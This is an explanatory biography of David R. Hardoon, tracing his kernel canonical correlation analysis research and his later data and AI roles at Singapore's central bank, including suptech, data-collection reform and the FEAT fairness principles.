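# David R. Hardoon: from kernel methods research to data and AI posts in finance

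## Machine learning research at Southampton and University College London

David Roi Hardoon is a machine learning researcher who became the first Chief Data Officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. He later held data and artificial intelligence (AI) posts at UnionBank and the Aboitiz group in the Philippines, at Standard Chartered and, since June 2026, at Accenture. Before these jobs, he spent about a decade in academic research, much of it on how to learn from two different descriptions of the same thing, such as a photograph and its caption.

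### Education and affiliations

Hardoon earned a first-class BSc in computer science and artificial intelligence at Royal Holloway, University of London, in 2002 and a doctorate in machine learning at the University of Southampton in 2006, according to his Routledge author page, *David Roi Hardoon*. An online bibliography of his work, *David R. Hardoon*, lists his thesis as "Semantic models for machine learning" but names no supervisor. His supervisor was probably John Shawe-Taylor, who led his research group at Southampton and co-wrote all of his main papers on canonical correlation analysis, the central method in this research.

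The research began before the move to Southampton. *Canonical correlation analysis*, a technical report by Hardoon, Szedmak and Shawe-Taylor dated 28 May 2003, gives their address as the computer science department at Royal Holloway. Shawe-Taylor left for Southampton that year, according to Orbicom's *Shawe-Taylor, John*. The 2004 journal version has a Southampton address and an acknowledgement that the three did most of the work at Royal Holloway. Shawe-Taylor later became director of the Centre for Computational Statistics and Machine Learning at University College London (UCL), and by 2009 Hardoon was publishing from the same centre.

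### Canonical correlation analysis

The statistician Harold Hotelling proposed canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936. It applies to two sets of measurements of the same items, and machine learning researchers call each set a "view". For captioned photographs, one view might be a list of numbers x describing the colours and textures in each picture, and the other a list y counting the words in each caption.

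The two views may be strongly related even if no single colour measurement tracks any single word, so CCA works with weighted sums. It multiplies each of a picture's measurements by its weight in w_x and adds the results to get one number, w_x'x. A second set of weights, w_y, does the same for each caption. CCA chooses both sets of weights so that the two numbers correlate as strongly as possible across the whole collection.

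Three matrices contain all the information needed. C_xx holds the covariances among the picture measurements, C_yy those among the word counts, and C_xy those between the two views (all after subtracting the averages). The correlation to maximise is

ρ = w_x'C_xy w_y / √[(w_x'C_xx w_x)(w_y'C_yy w_y)]

The numerator is the covariance of the two weighted sums and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Doubling all the weights in w_x doubles both, so the scale of the weights is arbitrary. One can therefore fix each sum's variance at 1 and maximise the numerator alone. Setting the derivatives to zero then leads to an eigenvalue problem:

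C_xy C_yy⁻¹ C_yx w_x = λ² C_xx w_x

The largest λ is the highest correlation that any weighting can achieve, and the matching w_y is C_yy⁻¹C_yx w_x / λ. The other solutions give further pairs of weighted sums with progressively lower correlations.

A small case makes this concrete. Suppose each view has two features, C_xx and C_yy are both the identity matrix (every feature has variance 1 and features within a view do not correlate), and

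C_xy = [[0, 0.8], [0.3, 0]]

The first feature of x is uncorrelated with the first of y, and the second with the second, because both diagonal entries of C_xy are zero. In the eigenvalue problem, the matrix on the left becomes C_xy C_yx = [[0.64, 0], [0, 0.09]], so λ² is 0.64 or 0.09. The first canonical correlation is 0.8, and its weights, w_x = (1, 0) and w_y = (0, 1), pair the first feature of x with the second of y. The second canonical correlation is 0.3 and pairs the other two. Mixing the features within each view does not raise the correlation above 0.8. For example, equal weights on both features in both views give 0.55.

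### Kernels, and why kernel CCA needs regularisation

CCA finds only linear relationships. To find nonlinear ones, it can be run on a longer list of features φ(x) for each item x, which might include squares and products of the original measurements. These lists can be very long, even infinite, but a kernel makes it unnecessary to write them out. A kernel is a function K(x, z) that computes the inner product of φ(x) and φ(z) directly from x and z. For example, if each item has two measurements, the square of the inner product of x and z equals the inner product of the lists (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) and (z₁², √2·z₁z₂, z₂²).

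To use kernels, one rewrites CCA so that the data enter only through such inner products. The weights on features become combinations of the training examples, with one coefficient per example (α for the first view, β for the second). If K_x and K_y are the tables of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, the quantity to maximise becomes

ρ = α'K_x K_y β / √[(α'K_x²α)(β'K_y²β)]

Colin Fyfe and Pei Ling Lai, Shotaro Akaho, and Francis Bach and Michael Jordan had all worked on kernel versions of canonical correlation analysis by 2002. *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, by Hardoon, Szedmak and Shawe-Taylor (2004), contributed a tutorial account of the method, a way of setting its main parameter, and an application to image search.

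They also explain why the formula fails if applied as it stands. The vector K_xα lists the values that the first view's weighting assigns to the training items. If K_x is invertible, some α will produce any given list of values. Suppose an arbitrary weighting of the captions gives three photographs the values 5, −1 and 2. Some weighting of the pictures will always give the same values, making the correlation a perfect 1. It would still be 1 if someone shuffled the captions among the photographs. The eigenvalue problem reduces to α = λ²α, which every α satisfies with λ = 1.

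A kernel matrix is invertible whenever the mapped training examples are linearly independent, which happens easily when there are more features than examples. So perfect correlation on the training data doesn't show whether the two views share any content.

Hardoon and colleagues addressed this with regularisation, which penalises complex solutions. They added a term to each half of the denominator, so that α'K_x²α became α'K_x²α + κα'K_xα, and likewise for β. The added term is κ times the squared length of the weight vector in feature space. It greatly lowers the score of a pair of directions that agree only because their weights are very large, but has little effect on a pair that agree with modest weights.

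To choose κ, Hardoon and his co-authors ran kernel CCA once on the true pairs of images and texts and once on randomly re-paired ones, then picked the value for which the two sets of eigenvalues differed most. With no penalty, the two sets could be identical, a clear sign of overfitting.

### Finding images from text

The 2004 experiment used 1,200 web images with attached text, 400 each from the classes sport, aviation and paintball. Hardoon and his co-authors trained on a random half of each class and tested on the other half. They described the images by colour and texture, and the texts by how often each term occurred. Their selection method set κ to 7. To keep the computation manageable, they replaced the full kernel matrices with smaller approximations.

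For each text query from the test set, the system projected the text and all 600 test images onto the directions kernel CCA had learned, then ranked the images by their inner product with the text. The ranking used no image labels or captions. The baseline was the generalised vector space model, an established technique that represents each text or image by its similarities to the training items.

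The authors scored two tasks, averaging over ten runs. In the first, the score was the share of retrieved images in the same class as the query. In the second, which they called mate retrieval, the score was the share of queries whose original image was among those retrieved.

| Task | Images retrieved | Generalised vector space model | Kernel CCA, 5 directions | Kernel CCA, 30 directions | Kernel CCA, 150 directions |
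|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 10 | 78.9% | 91.0% | 85.0% | – |
| Same class | 30 | 76.8% | 90.7% | 83.0% | – |
| Exact image | 10 | 8.0% | – | 17.2% | 59.5% |
| Exact image | 30 | 19.0% | – | 32.3% | 69.0% |

Kernel CCA performed best in every comparison, by far the widest margin being on the harder task. Five directions worked better than thirty for finding the right class, while finding the exact image needed as many as 150. The authors guessed that the first few directions capture the general topic and the later ones add detail, which helps to identify a particular picture but makes it harder to find the right class.

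The paper also gives overall scores, which average over every possible number of retrieved images. For exact matches, kernel CCA with 150 directions scores 93.0% and the older model scores 70.7%. These scores make both methods look better than they are, since random ranking would score about 50%. The top-10 figures are more informative because random ranking would score below 2%. The same-class task is easier than its scores suggest, because the three classes are so distinct and a random guess is right a third of the time.

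Regularisation more than doubled the overall same-class score with five directions, from 43.8% (not far above chance) at κ = 0 to 91.8% at κ = 7. To see how much performance their shuffling method had lost, the authors then searched for the κ that did best on the test data itself, which they admitted was loosely "cheating". The loss was less than one percentage point for exact matches. For same-class retrieval with thirty directions it was five points, somewhat more than their description of it as "very slight" suggests.

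### SVM-2K

Kernel CCA does not use labels. Researchers who wanted to classify items had been using it to extract what the two views have in common, then training a support vector machine (SVM) on the result. An SVM is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. However, the directions on which the two views agree may not be the ones that separate the classes.

In 2005 Farquhar, Hardoon and colleagues, in *Two view learning*, merged the two steps into one optimisation, which they named SVM-2K. It trains two SVMs at once, one for each view, and penalises them for disagreeing. If f_A(x) and f_B(x) are the outputs of the two classifiers for item x, the method minimises

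½‖w_A‖² + ½‖w_B‖² + C_A Σξᵢᴬ + C_B Σξᵢᴮ + D Σηᵢ

The first two terms keep the weights small, as in any SVM. The ξ terms measure how far each training item falls short of the correct side of the margin in each view. SVM-2K adds the last term, where each ηᵢ is the amount by which |f_A(xᵢ) − f_B(xᵢ)| exceeds a small tolerance ε, and D sets how heavily disagreement between the two views is penalized. To classify a new item, SVM-2K averages the two outputs and takes the sign.

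The experiments used photographs from the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, a public benchmark for object recognition. The task was to decide whether a picture contained a given type of object. The two views of each photograph came from two different ways of detecting and describing small patches of it. Training used 100 images with the object and 100 without, and testing used 100 new images.

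| Test accuracy (%) | SVM on first view | SVM on second view | Kernel CCA, then SVM | SVM-2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorbike | 94.05 | 91.15 | 94.19 | 94.34 |
| Bicycle | 91.58 | 91.15 | 90.28 | 93.47 |
| People | 91.58 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 92.74 |
| Car | 87.95 | 86.21 | 88.68 | 90.13 |

SVM-2K had the highest accuracy in all four categories, while the two-step method did worse than the better single SVM on bicycles and people. SVM-2K beat the better single SVM by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, a modest gain on a test of 100 images, where each image counts for a full point. The accuracies were reported without error bars.

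Hardoon and his coauthors were puzzled that SVM-2K worked, since forcing two classifiers to agree gives them less freedom to fit the data. They reasoned that less freedom means less overfitting. To check, they estimated Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. On motorbikes, people and cars, it was lower for SVM-2K than for either single SVM (for motorbikes, 1.26 against 1.65 and 1.72). On bicycles, SVM-2K gained almost two points even though its complexity was 1.28, higher than the first SVM's 0.93. This result does not fit the explanation, which probably holds only in part.

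### Convergence and sparse CCA

Choosing κ by shuffling works in practice but does not explain why a correlation found in one sample should hold for new data. In *Convergence Analysis of Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Hardoon and Shawe-Taylor (2009) addressed this question, again using Rademacher complexity. They defined a function that measures how closely an item's features from the two views match, and derived a bound on its error for items outside the training set. The sum of the squared lengths of the weight vectors controls how well the match carries over to new items. The penalty κ limits those lengths, so the analysis gives a theoretical reason for a step that the 2004 paper had justified mainly by experiment.

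*Statistical Consistency of Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Fukumizu, Bach and Gretton, 2007) had already given kernel CCA a theoretical footing. It proved that the functions kernel CCA estimates from a sample converge to the true ones, given a suitable condition on the regularisation.

A different weakness of CCA is that its solutions are hard to read. Every feature gets some weight, so a direction learned from bilingual documents is a mixture of thousands of words. Hardoon and Shawe-Taylor (2009), in *Sparse Canonical Correlation Analysis*, a preprint that the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2011, set out to use as few features as possible. Their method treats the two views differently. It describes one language by its words, with weights w, and the other by whole documents, through a kernel matrix K and coefficients e. Once the scale is fixed, maximising a correlation is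 the same as minimising a distance, so they minimised

‖X'w − Ke‖² + μ‖w‖₁ + γ‖ẽ‖₁

Here X'w and Ke are the values that the two views assign to each document pair. The other two terms penalise the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Setting every weight to zero would minimise the whole expression, so the method fixes the coefficient of one chosen document at 1 and penalises only the rest, written ẽ. Each solution links that document, and perhaps a few similar ones, to a short list of words in the other language. The algorithm then removes the part of the data that this solution accounts for and moves on to the next document. It sets μ and γ from the data, without tuning.

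The test was again mate retrieval, which means finding a document's counterpart in the other language. On 300 English-French pairs, with 50 for training, sparse CCA and kernel CCA made similar errors. At 35 directions, sparse CCA used about 142 words, while kernel CCA used all 2,794. On 1,000 English-Spanish pairs, with 100 for training, the vocabulary averaged 49,212 words per language. Sparse CCA was more accurate throughout and never used more than 460 words.

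The comparison was fair, and if anything favored kernel CCA over the new method, because the authors gave kernel CCA the penalty that worked best on the test data. It was also narrow. Both methods used a linear kernel, so the result concerns the value of discarding words and has no bearing on nonlinear patterns. Some of the authors' choices were also rough. For instance, they took the documents in numerical order because trying every possible choice at each step would have required too much computation.

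### Other applications, and what came after

Hardoon applied related methods to other kinds of paired data. *David R. Hardoon* lists a 2007 article on analysing functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) brain scans with kernel CCA, several papers between 2007 and 2010 on using eye movements to infer what a person is searching for, and a 2004 paper on identifying famous musicians from their playing style.

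Researchers still use kernel CCA for brain imaging. *Nonlinear KCCA in fMRI activation analysis*, a June 2026 paper, proposes a new way to learn the kernel mapping. Like Hardoon's choice of κ in 2004, the method relies on a comparison with shuffled data. For images and text, large neural networks have replaced kernel CCA. A common approach, popularised by OpenAI's CLIP model in 2021, trains one network on pictures and another on captions, using hundreds of millions of pairs, so that each picture ends up close to its own caption in a shared space and far from other captions.

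Thirty-one of the 33 entries in Hardoon's bibliography date from 2013 or earlier. One of the two later entries is a 2022 study of gender bias in lending, which he co-wrote long after leaving academic research for business.

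## From business analytics to the first data office at Singapore's central bank

Hardoon left full-time research for business analytics, the use of data and statistical models to guide a company's decisions. He worked for a software company and a consulting firm, then co-founded a data company. MAS hired him in 2017.

### SAS, Ernst & Young and Azendian

His first job in industry was probably head of analytics at the Singapore office of SAS, which sells statistical software. Galit Shmueli mentioned his experience there when announcing their co-written book in 2013. He also headed the business analytics practice at the accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Young, where he was an associate director and presented its services to clients in different industries. He then co-founded the data firm Azendian Solutions and was its executive director and chief of analytics until he joined MAS.

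The exact dates of these jobs are uncertain. Hardoon was still publishing from UCL in 2009, so he probably worked at SAS sometime between then and early 2013. His undated Routledge biography lists Ernst & Young as his current employer. The page also promotes the 2013 book, so he was probably there around that time. That would put the start of Azendian between 2013 and early 2017.

While at Ernst & Young, he was also an adjunct faculty member in the School of Information Systems at Singapore Management University (SMU) and an honorary senior research associate at the UCL centre where he had done some of his research on canonical correlation analysis.

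### The 2013 book

Hardoon and Shmueli wrote *Getting Started with Business Analytics* (2013) for readers with no prior knowledge or technical skills, and also intended it as a text for MBA students and executives. According to Shmueli, people kept asking them what business analytics is, what it is not and how to get started. The book is mainly an introduction, but they chose to describe the field from a non-commercial standpoint. Hardoon knew the commercial side well, having worked for one company that sold analytics software and another that sold analytics advice.

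In common usage, business intelligence, the older term, summarises past events through reports and dashboards, while business analytics uses statistical models to estimate what will happen or help decide what to do about it. A bank's business intelligence report might show that 2% of customers closed their accounts last month. An analytics project would estimate how likely each remaining customer is to leave, so that the bank could decide whom to contact. The two overlap in practice, since models and reports need the same well-kept records.

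### The Data Analytics Group

MAS announced its new Data Analytics Group in February 2017, with Hardoon as Chief Data Officer and head of the group. Finextra's *Singapore's MAS sets up data analytics group* (2017) carried the news on 14 February, and the group started work on 15 March. It had three units, whose planned duties OpenGov Asia described in some detail:

- The Data Governance and Architecture Office would write data management policies, manage the collection and quality of data, maintain a catalogue of what MAS held, and publish official statistics.
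- The Specialist Analytics and Visualisation Office would analyse data with other MAS departments and give them reusable tools and code. It would also help to train staff and, with the IT department, build the technical infrastructure for this work.
- The Supervisory Technology Office would analyse data about financial firms and the financial sector. It would also work with MAS's fintech group to encourage firms to use data analytics, including to make compliance cheaper.

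Hardoon reported to Ong Chong Tee, the deputy managing director for financial supervision. This placed his group on the side of MAS that oversees banks, insurers and markets, although two of its three units served the whole organisation, which also sets monetary policy. Hamblin (2017), in *Singapore regulator sets up data analysis group*, wrote that some of the units seemed "slanted heavily towards surveillance". That fits the reporting line, but much of the planned work was ordinary data management.

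In May 2017, two months into the job, Hardoon told a conference that MAS was working to organise its data better, introduce tools such as machine learning, improve its infrastructure and train its people, according to Central Banking's *MAS seeking to build data science community, says chief data officer*.

His contributor biography, Central Banking's *David Hardoon*, credits him with establishing and leading "first-of-a-kind" initiatives in supervisory technology (suptech) and data collection. For suptech, this is too generous. In *Financial regulation*, a speech given five days after Hardoon's group started, MAS's managing director Ravi Menon (2017) said that MAS had already begun using clustering and network analysis to supervise markets and monitor money laundering risks. He also cited the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which had searched millions of trading records and identified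 more than 8,000 retail customers for whom an investment in certain complex debt was unsuitable. Menon said MAS would "soon" set up a dedicated suptech unit to bring its own efforts together. Hardoon's group therefore took over, or joined, work that others had begun.

Some evidence suggests that a dedicated unit helps. In a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, Gambacorta, Prenio and Lauridsen found that having such a unit was the most important factor in increasing the number of suptech applications an authority put into use. The number of applications in use does not measure how much they achieve.

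### Finding networks in suspicious transaction reports

Suptech covers both collecting data from financial firms and analysing it. In *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)*, Broeders and Prenio (2018) concluded from the experience of early users that it can make supervision more effective and cut costs, but also brings operational risks and data, resource and legal problems.

Detecting money laundering was one of the first uses of data analytics at MAS. When a bank suspects that a customer's money comes from crime, it files a suspicious transaction report. Menon (2017), in *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0*, put the number of these reports at 3,000 a month and said that MAS was working on a system to search them.

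Each bank sees only its own customers. Suppose one bank reports company P for unexplained payments to company Q, a second reports Q for payments to R, and a third reports R for payments back to P. Each report might look minor on its own. Network analysis treats every person, company or account as a point and every reported link as a line between two points. Combining the three reports shows that the money moves in a circle.

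A supervisor can then ask which banks handled the payments and whether their controls should have stopped them. Catching the launderers is the job of the police. According to *Suptech applications for anti-money laundering* (Coelho, De Simoni and Prenio, 2019), supervisors in most countries do not have access to suspicious transaction reports, so MAS had an unusually good source of data.

By July 2018 MAS was using the method. Ho Hern Shin, an assistant managing director at MAS, told a seminar that it had helped identify suspicious networks and focus supervisors' attention on higher-risk accounts, according to a press report reposted in guanyu9news' *MAS joining the dots on illicit fund flows with data analytics* (2018). Ho did not say how many networks were found or how many cases followed.

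The system was also simpler than some descriptions of it suggested. Coelho and colleagues reported that, as of August 2019, MAS ran its network analysis only on the structured fields of the reports, such as amounts and the names of the parties. Each report also has free text in which the bank explains its suspicion. If the bank identified a relative as the source of the money only in this text, the analysis would miss the connection. MAS was exploring language processing software to extract such relationships from the text.

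*Combatting Financial Crime Through New Technologies Built On Strong Fundamentals* (Loo, 2019), an October 2019 speech by another MAS assistant managing director, gave the most specific results, from two cases. In the first, MAS gave a bank the names of five people who might be laundering money. The bank found 45 customers connected to them and had so far decided to close 13 accounts, with the rest still under review. In the second, MAS gave a bank the names of 15 suspected shell companies. The bank confirmed that all 15 were involved in suspicious transactions and used network analysis to find 16 related entities that also behaved suspiciously.

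These cases show that names from MAS could lead banks to accounts they wanted to investigate or close. They are weaker evidence that MAS's own software worked, because Loo did not explain how MAS had picked the names, and the banks did the searching that followed. Loo also gave no figures for tips that produced no results. A bank may close an account because it looks risky, without proof of a crime.

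It is also unclear how much of this work Hardoon's group did. Loo credited the network analysis to a data analytics team inside MAS's Anti-Money Laundering Department, while Coelho and colleagues wrote that the Supervisory Technology Office supported that department's analytics. The office and the team most likely shared the work.

Other supervisors were building similar tools. The Dutch central bank had one that looked for related people sending money to the same recipients in high-risk countries through different money transfer offices. Police had used its results in several operations, and the results had also led to the suspension of one firm's licence. This is better evidence of practical effect than MAS had published by then, but Coelho and colleagues warned that showing such tools save time is much easier than showing they reduce money laundering, partly because cases can take so long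 to prove.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore has continued in this direction. In May 2026 it announced a trial of machine learning to detect scams before they succeed, using data from five banks.

### Detecting market manipulation

The other main use of suptech was in the stock market. People who secretly cooperate can make a share look more popular than it is. If account A sells shares to B, B sells them to C, and C sells them back to A, the trading volume rises although nobody's holdings have changed. Other investors may mistake the trading for real demand and push up the price.

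In March 2017 MAS was still developing algorithms to identify such groups. By November, according to Menon, it had a system that analysed trading behaviour to find accounts that might be acting together to move prices or trading in circles. Menon did not say how many groups it had found.

A later tool, Project Apollo, helped investigators assess leads. MAS developed it in-house in 2018 and described it in its first enforcement report, in March 2019. Apollo modelled the traits of manipulative trading that human experts had identified. According to Asia Insurance Review's *Regulator extol benefits of technology in understanding risk*, it calculates key measures of the trading in question and predicts how likely an expert is to conclude that manipulation occurred. It then refers suspicious trades to human experts, who make the judgement.

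MAS reported that Apollo was 98% accurate. East & Partners' *MAS builds system to identify rogue trading early* (2019) explains that the test used past cases in which investigators had already found manipulation. The figure is therefore the share of known manipulators that Apollo detected, and a program that flagged every trade as manipulative would have scored 100% on the same test. Malay Mail (2019) instead took the figure to mean that Apollo could correctly assess whether manipulation had occurred 98% of the time.

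Investigators also need to know how often Apollo flags innocent trading, which the 98% figure does not measure. Suppose they have 1,000 leads, of which 50 involve real manipulation. Apollo would catch 49 of the 50. If it also flagged 5% of the innocent leads, that would add about 48 false alarms, and roughly half of its warnings would be right. If it flagged 30% of them, there would be 285 false alarms, and only about one warning in seven would be right.

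According to Central Banking's *MAS uses machine learning to spot market manipulation*, Apollo draws on data from past misconduct cases. If some of the test cases were also used to build the model, the score would be too high, for much the same reason that unregularised kernel CCA finds perfect correlations in its training data. Press coverage credited MAS as a whole with Apollo, so Hardoon's part in it is unclear.

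### Asking for the same data only once

Hardoon's role is clearer in the reform of data collection. Financial firms complained that MAS asked for the same figures more than once, in different forms and for different departments. Firms often copied the numbers into MAS's templates by hand, and MAS also processed them by hand. In November 2017 Menon promised "zero duplication" and said firms could refuse if MAS asked for the same data twice.

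On 14 March 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a three-part roadmap, with Hardoon as its spokesman. He called it a "fundamental review" of how MAS collected data and said he hoped firms could eventually use the shared data to improve their own operations.

The first was a firm's right, from 31 March 2018, to decline to provide structured data that it had already given MAS in a regular return. In MAS's example, a firm had reported its gross profits for the first three quarters of 2016 and then received a request for all four. It could decline to repeat the first three but had to supply the fourth.

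The right covered only identical data that MAS had both requested and received after 31 March 2018, so no data qualified on its first day. A firm could not omit part of an existing return because it overlapped with another. It also had to prove, within 14 days of the submission deadline, that it had already sent the data. MAS planned to extend the right to surveys and one-off requests and to eliminate all duplication by the end of 2019.

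The second part was a move to machine-readable formats, for new regulatory returns from April 2018 and for new surveys and one-off requests from 2019. The initial standard was low enough that Excel files met it.

The third part, more detailed data, changed the most. MAS had been asking banks for totals, such as loans to each industry and each country. Suppose a bank reports S$100 million in loans to shipping firms and S$100 million to property firms, and separately reports S$40 million lent in Indonesia and S$160 million in Singapore. If MAS wants to know how much the bank has lent to Indonesian shipping firms, the answer could be anything from zero to S$40 million, so MAS has to ask again. If the bank instead sends a list of loans, each labelled with its industry and country, MAS can calculate all of these figures itself.

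Making fewer requests to banks means that each request has to cover far more data. In May 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued new reporting standards for banks, with more detail on assets and liabilities by currency, country and industry. While these were still a proposal, one person quoted in WatersTechnology's *Can automation prevent regulation consternation* estimated that banks would have to submit about 80 times as many data points, many of which MAS had never required before. MAS first proposed giving banks six to nine months to prepare, but the final version gave them more than two years, until 1 October 2020.

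That date was nine months after MAS's deadline for ending duplication. Because MAS was removing overlaps from existing returns only as it revised them, some duplication in bank reporting probably continued after the deadline. There seems to be no published count of the requests that firms declined or the hours they saved. The right to refuse and the new reporting standards changed the rules, but it is unclear whether they made reporting cheaper overall, especially for banks that had to build new systems to supply the extra detail.

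## The FEAT principles and the post of AI adviser at MAS

Most of Hardoon's early work at MAS concerned how the regulator itself collected and analysed data. In 2018 he also began working on guidance for financial firms that use artificial intelligence and data analytics (AIDA). This guidance became the FEAT principles, which cover fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency.

### The committee

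MAS set up the FEAT Committee with Hardoon and Hsieh Fu Hua as co-chairs. Hsieh had co-founded the financial firm PrimePartners and chaired the UOB banking group. OpenGov Asia listed eight other members. Six worked for the Singaporean banks DBS, OCBC and UOB, the British bank Standard Chartered, the insurer Allianz and the stock exchange SGX. The other two were advisers, the senior lawyer V K Rajah and the company director Teo Swee Lian. Hardoon was the only serving MAS official, and nobody on the list represented borrowers or other customers.

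The plan was to consult the industry in the second quarter of 2018 and finish by the end of the year. MAS published the principles on 12 November. Its announcement, reprinted by Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (2018), mentions feedback from financial institutions, industry associations, fintech firms, technology providers and academics.

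MAS wanted firms to use more AI and to use it carefully. Shortly before the committee started work, MAS had offered S$27 million in grants for AI and data analytics in finance, Finextra reported. When the principles were published, Hardoon said they "lay the foundation for a thriving AI and data analytics ecosystem" and that the industry needed to use these technologies responsibly and ethically. He also called the principles a first step.

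### What the principles ask of a bank

FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reprints all 14 principles in full. Each is a single sentence, so an example helps show how they apply. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans. The model takes each applicant's income, existing debts and years in their current job, estimates the chance of repayment, and approves everyone above a cutoff.

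Four of the principles are about fairness. Under two of these, which are the hardest to apply, the bank should justify certain decisions and inputs. Under the other two, it should regularly check that its data and models are accurate, relevant and as free as possible of unintentional bias, and that the models behave as intended. For example, a model built on loans from a boom may underestimate defaults in a recession. Comparing predicted with actual defaults would show this.

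Under the two ethics principles, the bank should use AIDA in line with its own ethical standards and codes of conduct, and hold the model's decisions to at least the standards it applies to human ones. If the bank forbids its loan officers to turn people down because of their religion, the model must not do so either. Because both principles rely on the bank's existing standards, they require little of a bank whose standards are low.

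Five principles cover accountability. Someone at the bank with suitable authority has to approve the use of the model, and the board and management need to know about it. The bank is responsible for the model even if it bought it from another company. Applicants need a way to ask about a decision, appeal against it and have the bank review it. If a rejected applicant proves that the bank's records omit two years of employment, the review has to take this into account.

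Under the three transparency principles, the bank tells customers in its general communications that it uses AIDA. Applicants may learn nothing more unless they ask. If they do, the bank explains which data it used, how the data affected the decision and what the consequences may be. For example, it might tell someone that a short time in their job counted against them. The bank does not have to publish its source code, and OpenGov Asia notes a concern that people could use some kinds of disclosure to manipulate a model.

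### Justifying disadvantage and the use of personal attributes

Under one of the two justifiability principles, the bank's decisions should not systematically disadvantage any individual or group unless the bank can justify them. Under the other, the bank must justify using personal attributes, such as age or gender, as inputs to the model. Neither principle is an outright ban, although the law may separately restrict the use of some attributes.

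Suppose 1,000 people aged 30 or over and 1,000 younger people apply for loans, and the model approves 760 of the older applicants and 620 of the younger ones. The model does not use age, so the bank has no use of age to justify, but the approval rates still differ by 14 percentage points. One likely cause is the number of years in the current job, which partly stands in for age because few 24-year-olds have held the same job for ten years.

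The bank might reply that people who have recently changed jobs default more often, which is a reasonable defence if the data support it. But if job history adds almost nothing to the accuracy of a model that already uses income and debts, the bank could drop it and narrow the gap. The principle leaves open whether the bank has to look for such alternatives. OpenGov Asia's summary suggests that it should, because the summary treats justification as the minimum for cases where a firm cannot prevent the disadvantage.

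The bank might instead consider adding age to the model, and would have to justify doing so. This could hurt younger applicants if the model gives them lower scores for their age, but it could also help them. Two years in a job is normal at 25 and more unusual at 50, and a model that includes age can account for this. Leaving out a personal attribute therefore does not guarantee a fairer result, and a bank that avoids personal attributes may have a larger disadvantage to explain. Hardoon's 2022 study of lending examined a similar problem with gender.

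The principles also do not specify who decides whether a justification is good enough. None of them requires the bank to send its reasons to MAS or publish them, so in practice the bank mostly decides this itself.

### Voluntary principles without a measure of fairness

FEAT is voluntary, and MAS said it did not mean the principles to be prescriptive. A bank that wanted to follow them would have trouble knowing whether it had succeeded. According to Gradient Institute's *Enabling financial institutions to evaluate AI for ethical outcomes*, the fairness principles look simple but do not settle when a group is "systematically disadvantaged", or which of the many existing fairness measures a firm should use. The institute, an Australian research organisation, is sympathetic to the principles, having worked with MAS on putting them into practice.

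The choice of measure matters because reasonable measures can give different results. Suppose that 800 of the older applicants and 600 of the younger ones would repay a loan. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It therefore approves 720 + 40 = 760 older applicants and 540 + 80 = 620 younger ones, the same numbers as before.

| Measure | Aged 30 or over | Under 30 | Who seems worse off |
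|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 76% | 62% | Younger applicants |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 90% | 90% | Neither |
| Approved loans that default | 5.3% | 12.9% | Older applicants, who arguably face a stricter standard |

Adjusting the model cannot make the two groups equal on all three measures. The share of approved loans that borrowers repay is

(approval rate among those who would repay × share of applicants who would repay) / overall approval rate

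In the older group, 80% of applicants would repay, compared with 60% in the younger one. If each of the two approval rates in the formula were the same for both groups, the repayment rates on approved loans would have to differ. A real bank also does not learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can only estimate the figures in the middle row.

The US think tank Atlantic Council (2021) made the broader criticism that AI ethics statements are easy for organisations to adopt. It is harder to specify what a term like transparency requires in a particular setting, and to build the capacity to act on it.

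Still, there was a good case for starting with general principles. The measures conflict, so requiring every firm to use the same one would have been wrong for many uses. A fair way to approve loans may be a poor way to detect insurance fraud. The firms also differed widely in their experience with data. Hardoon later described a "long tail" of firms, some perhaps with only five people, that made little use of data. Detailed rules that suited a large bank might have made no sense for them.

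The drawback of this approach is that its effects are hard to judge. Gradient Institute hoped that firms would publish their fairness assessments for outsiders to comment on. Without many published assessments, it is difficult to tell whether FEAT led firms to change their models or only to describe them differently.

### The Veritas methods

MAS tried to fill the gap in measurement through Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and technology firms. In 2020 Gradient Institute, HSBC, UOB and several other members developed a method for assessing AI systems against the fairness principles, with case studies on credit scoring and customer marketing.

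The consortium had grown to 27 members by the time it released five white papers, which Rahmat Lim's *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* (2022) dates to 4 February 2022. They contained a checklist for firms to use while developing a system, an improved fairness method, new methods for the other three FEAT principles, and case studies. According to Mondo Visione, different teams tested the methods on different problems. For instance, Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software firm Truera applied the transparency method to credit risk scoring, and Swiss Re and Accenture applied the fairness method to insurance underwriting. The consortium also released free software that calculates fairness measures.

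With these methods, the bank in the example would first have to state what it meant by fairness, then identify the relevant personal attributes and calculate the results for each group. The bank would still choose the objective, and could pick whichever made its model look best, such as the one in the middle row of the table. Veritas addressed much of the complaint that FEAT did not explain how to measure fairness, but it did not settle which measure to prefer and was no more binding than the principles.

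### The 2026 guidelines on AI risk

MAS has since set firmer expectations. It consulted on its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. As of December 2026, the guidelines are due to take effect on 7 October 2027, when firms should meet the parts on oversight and risk management systems. Firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet the parts on AI life cycle controls and on capability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

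The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. They call for boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, with clear accountability, and for firms to manage these risks from development to use. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) led with firms' responsibility for AI they get from others, which FEAT had already set out in 2018. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

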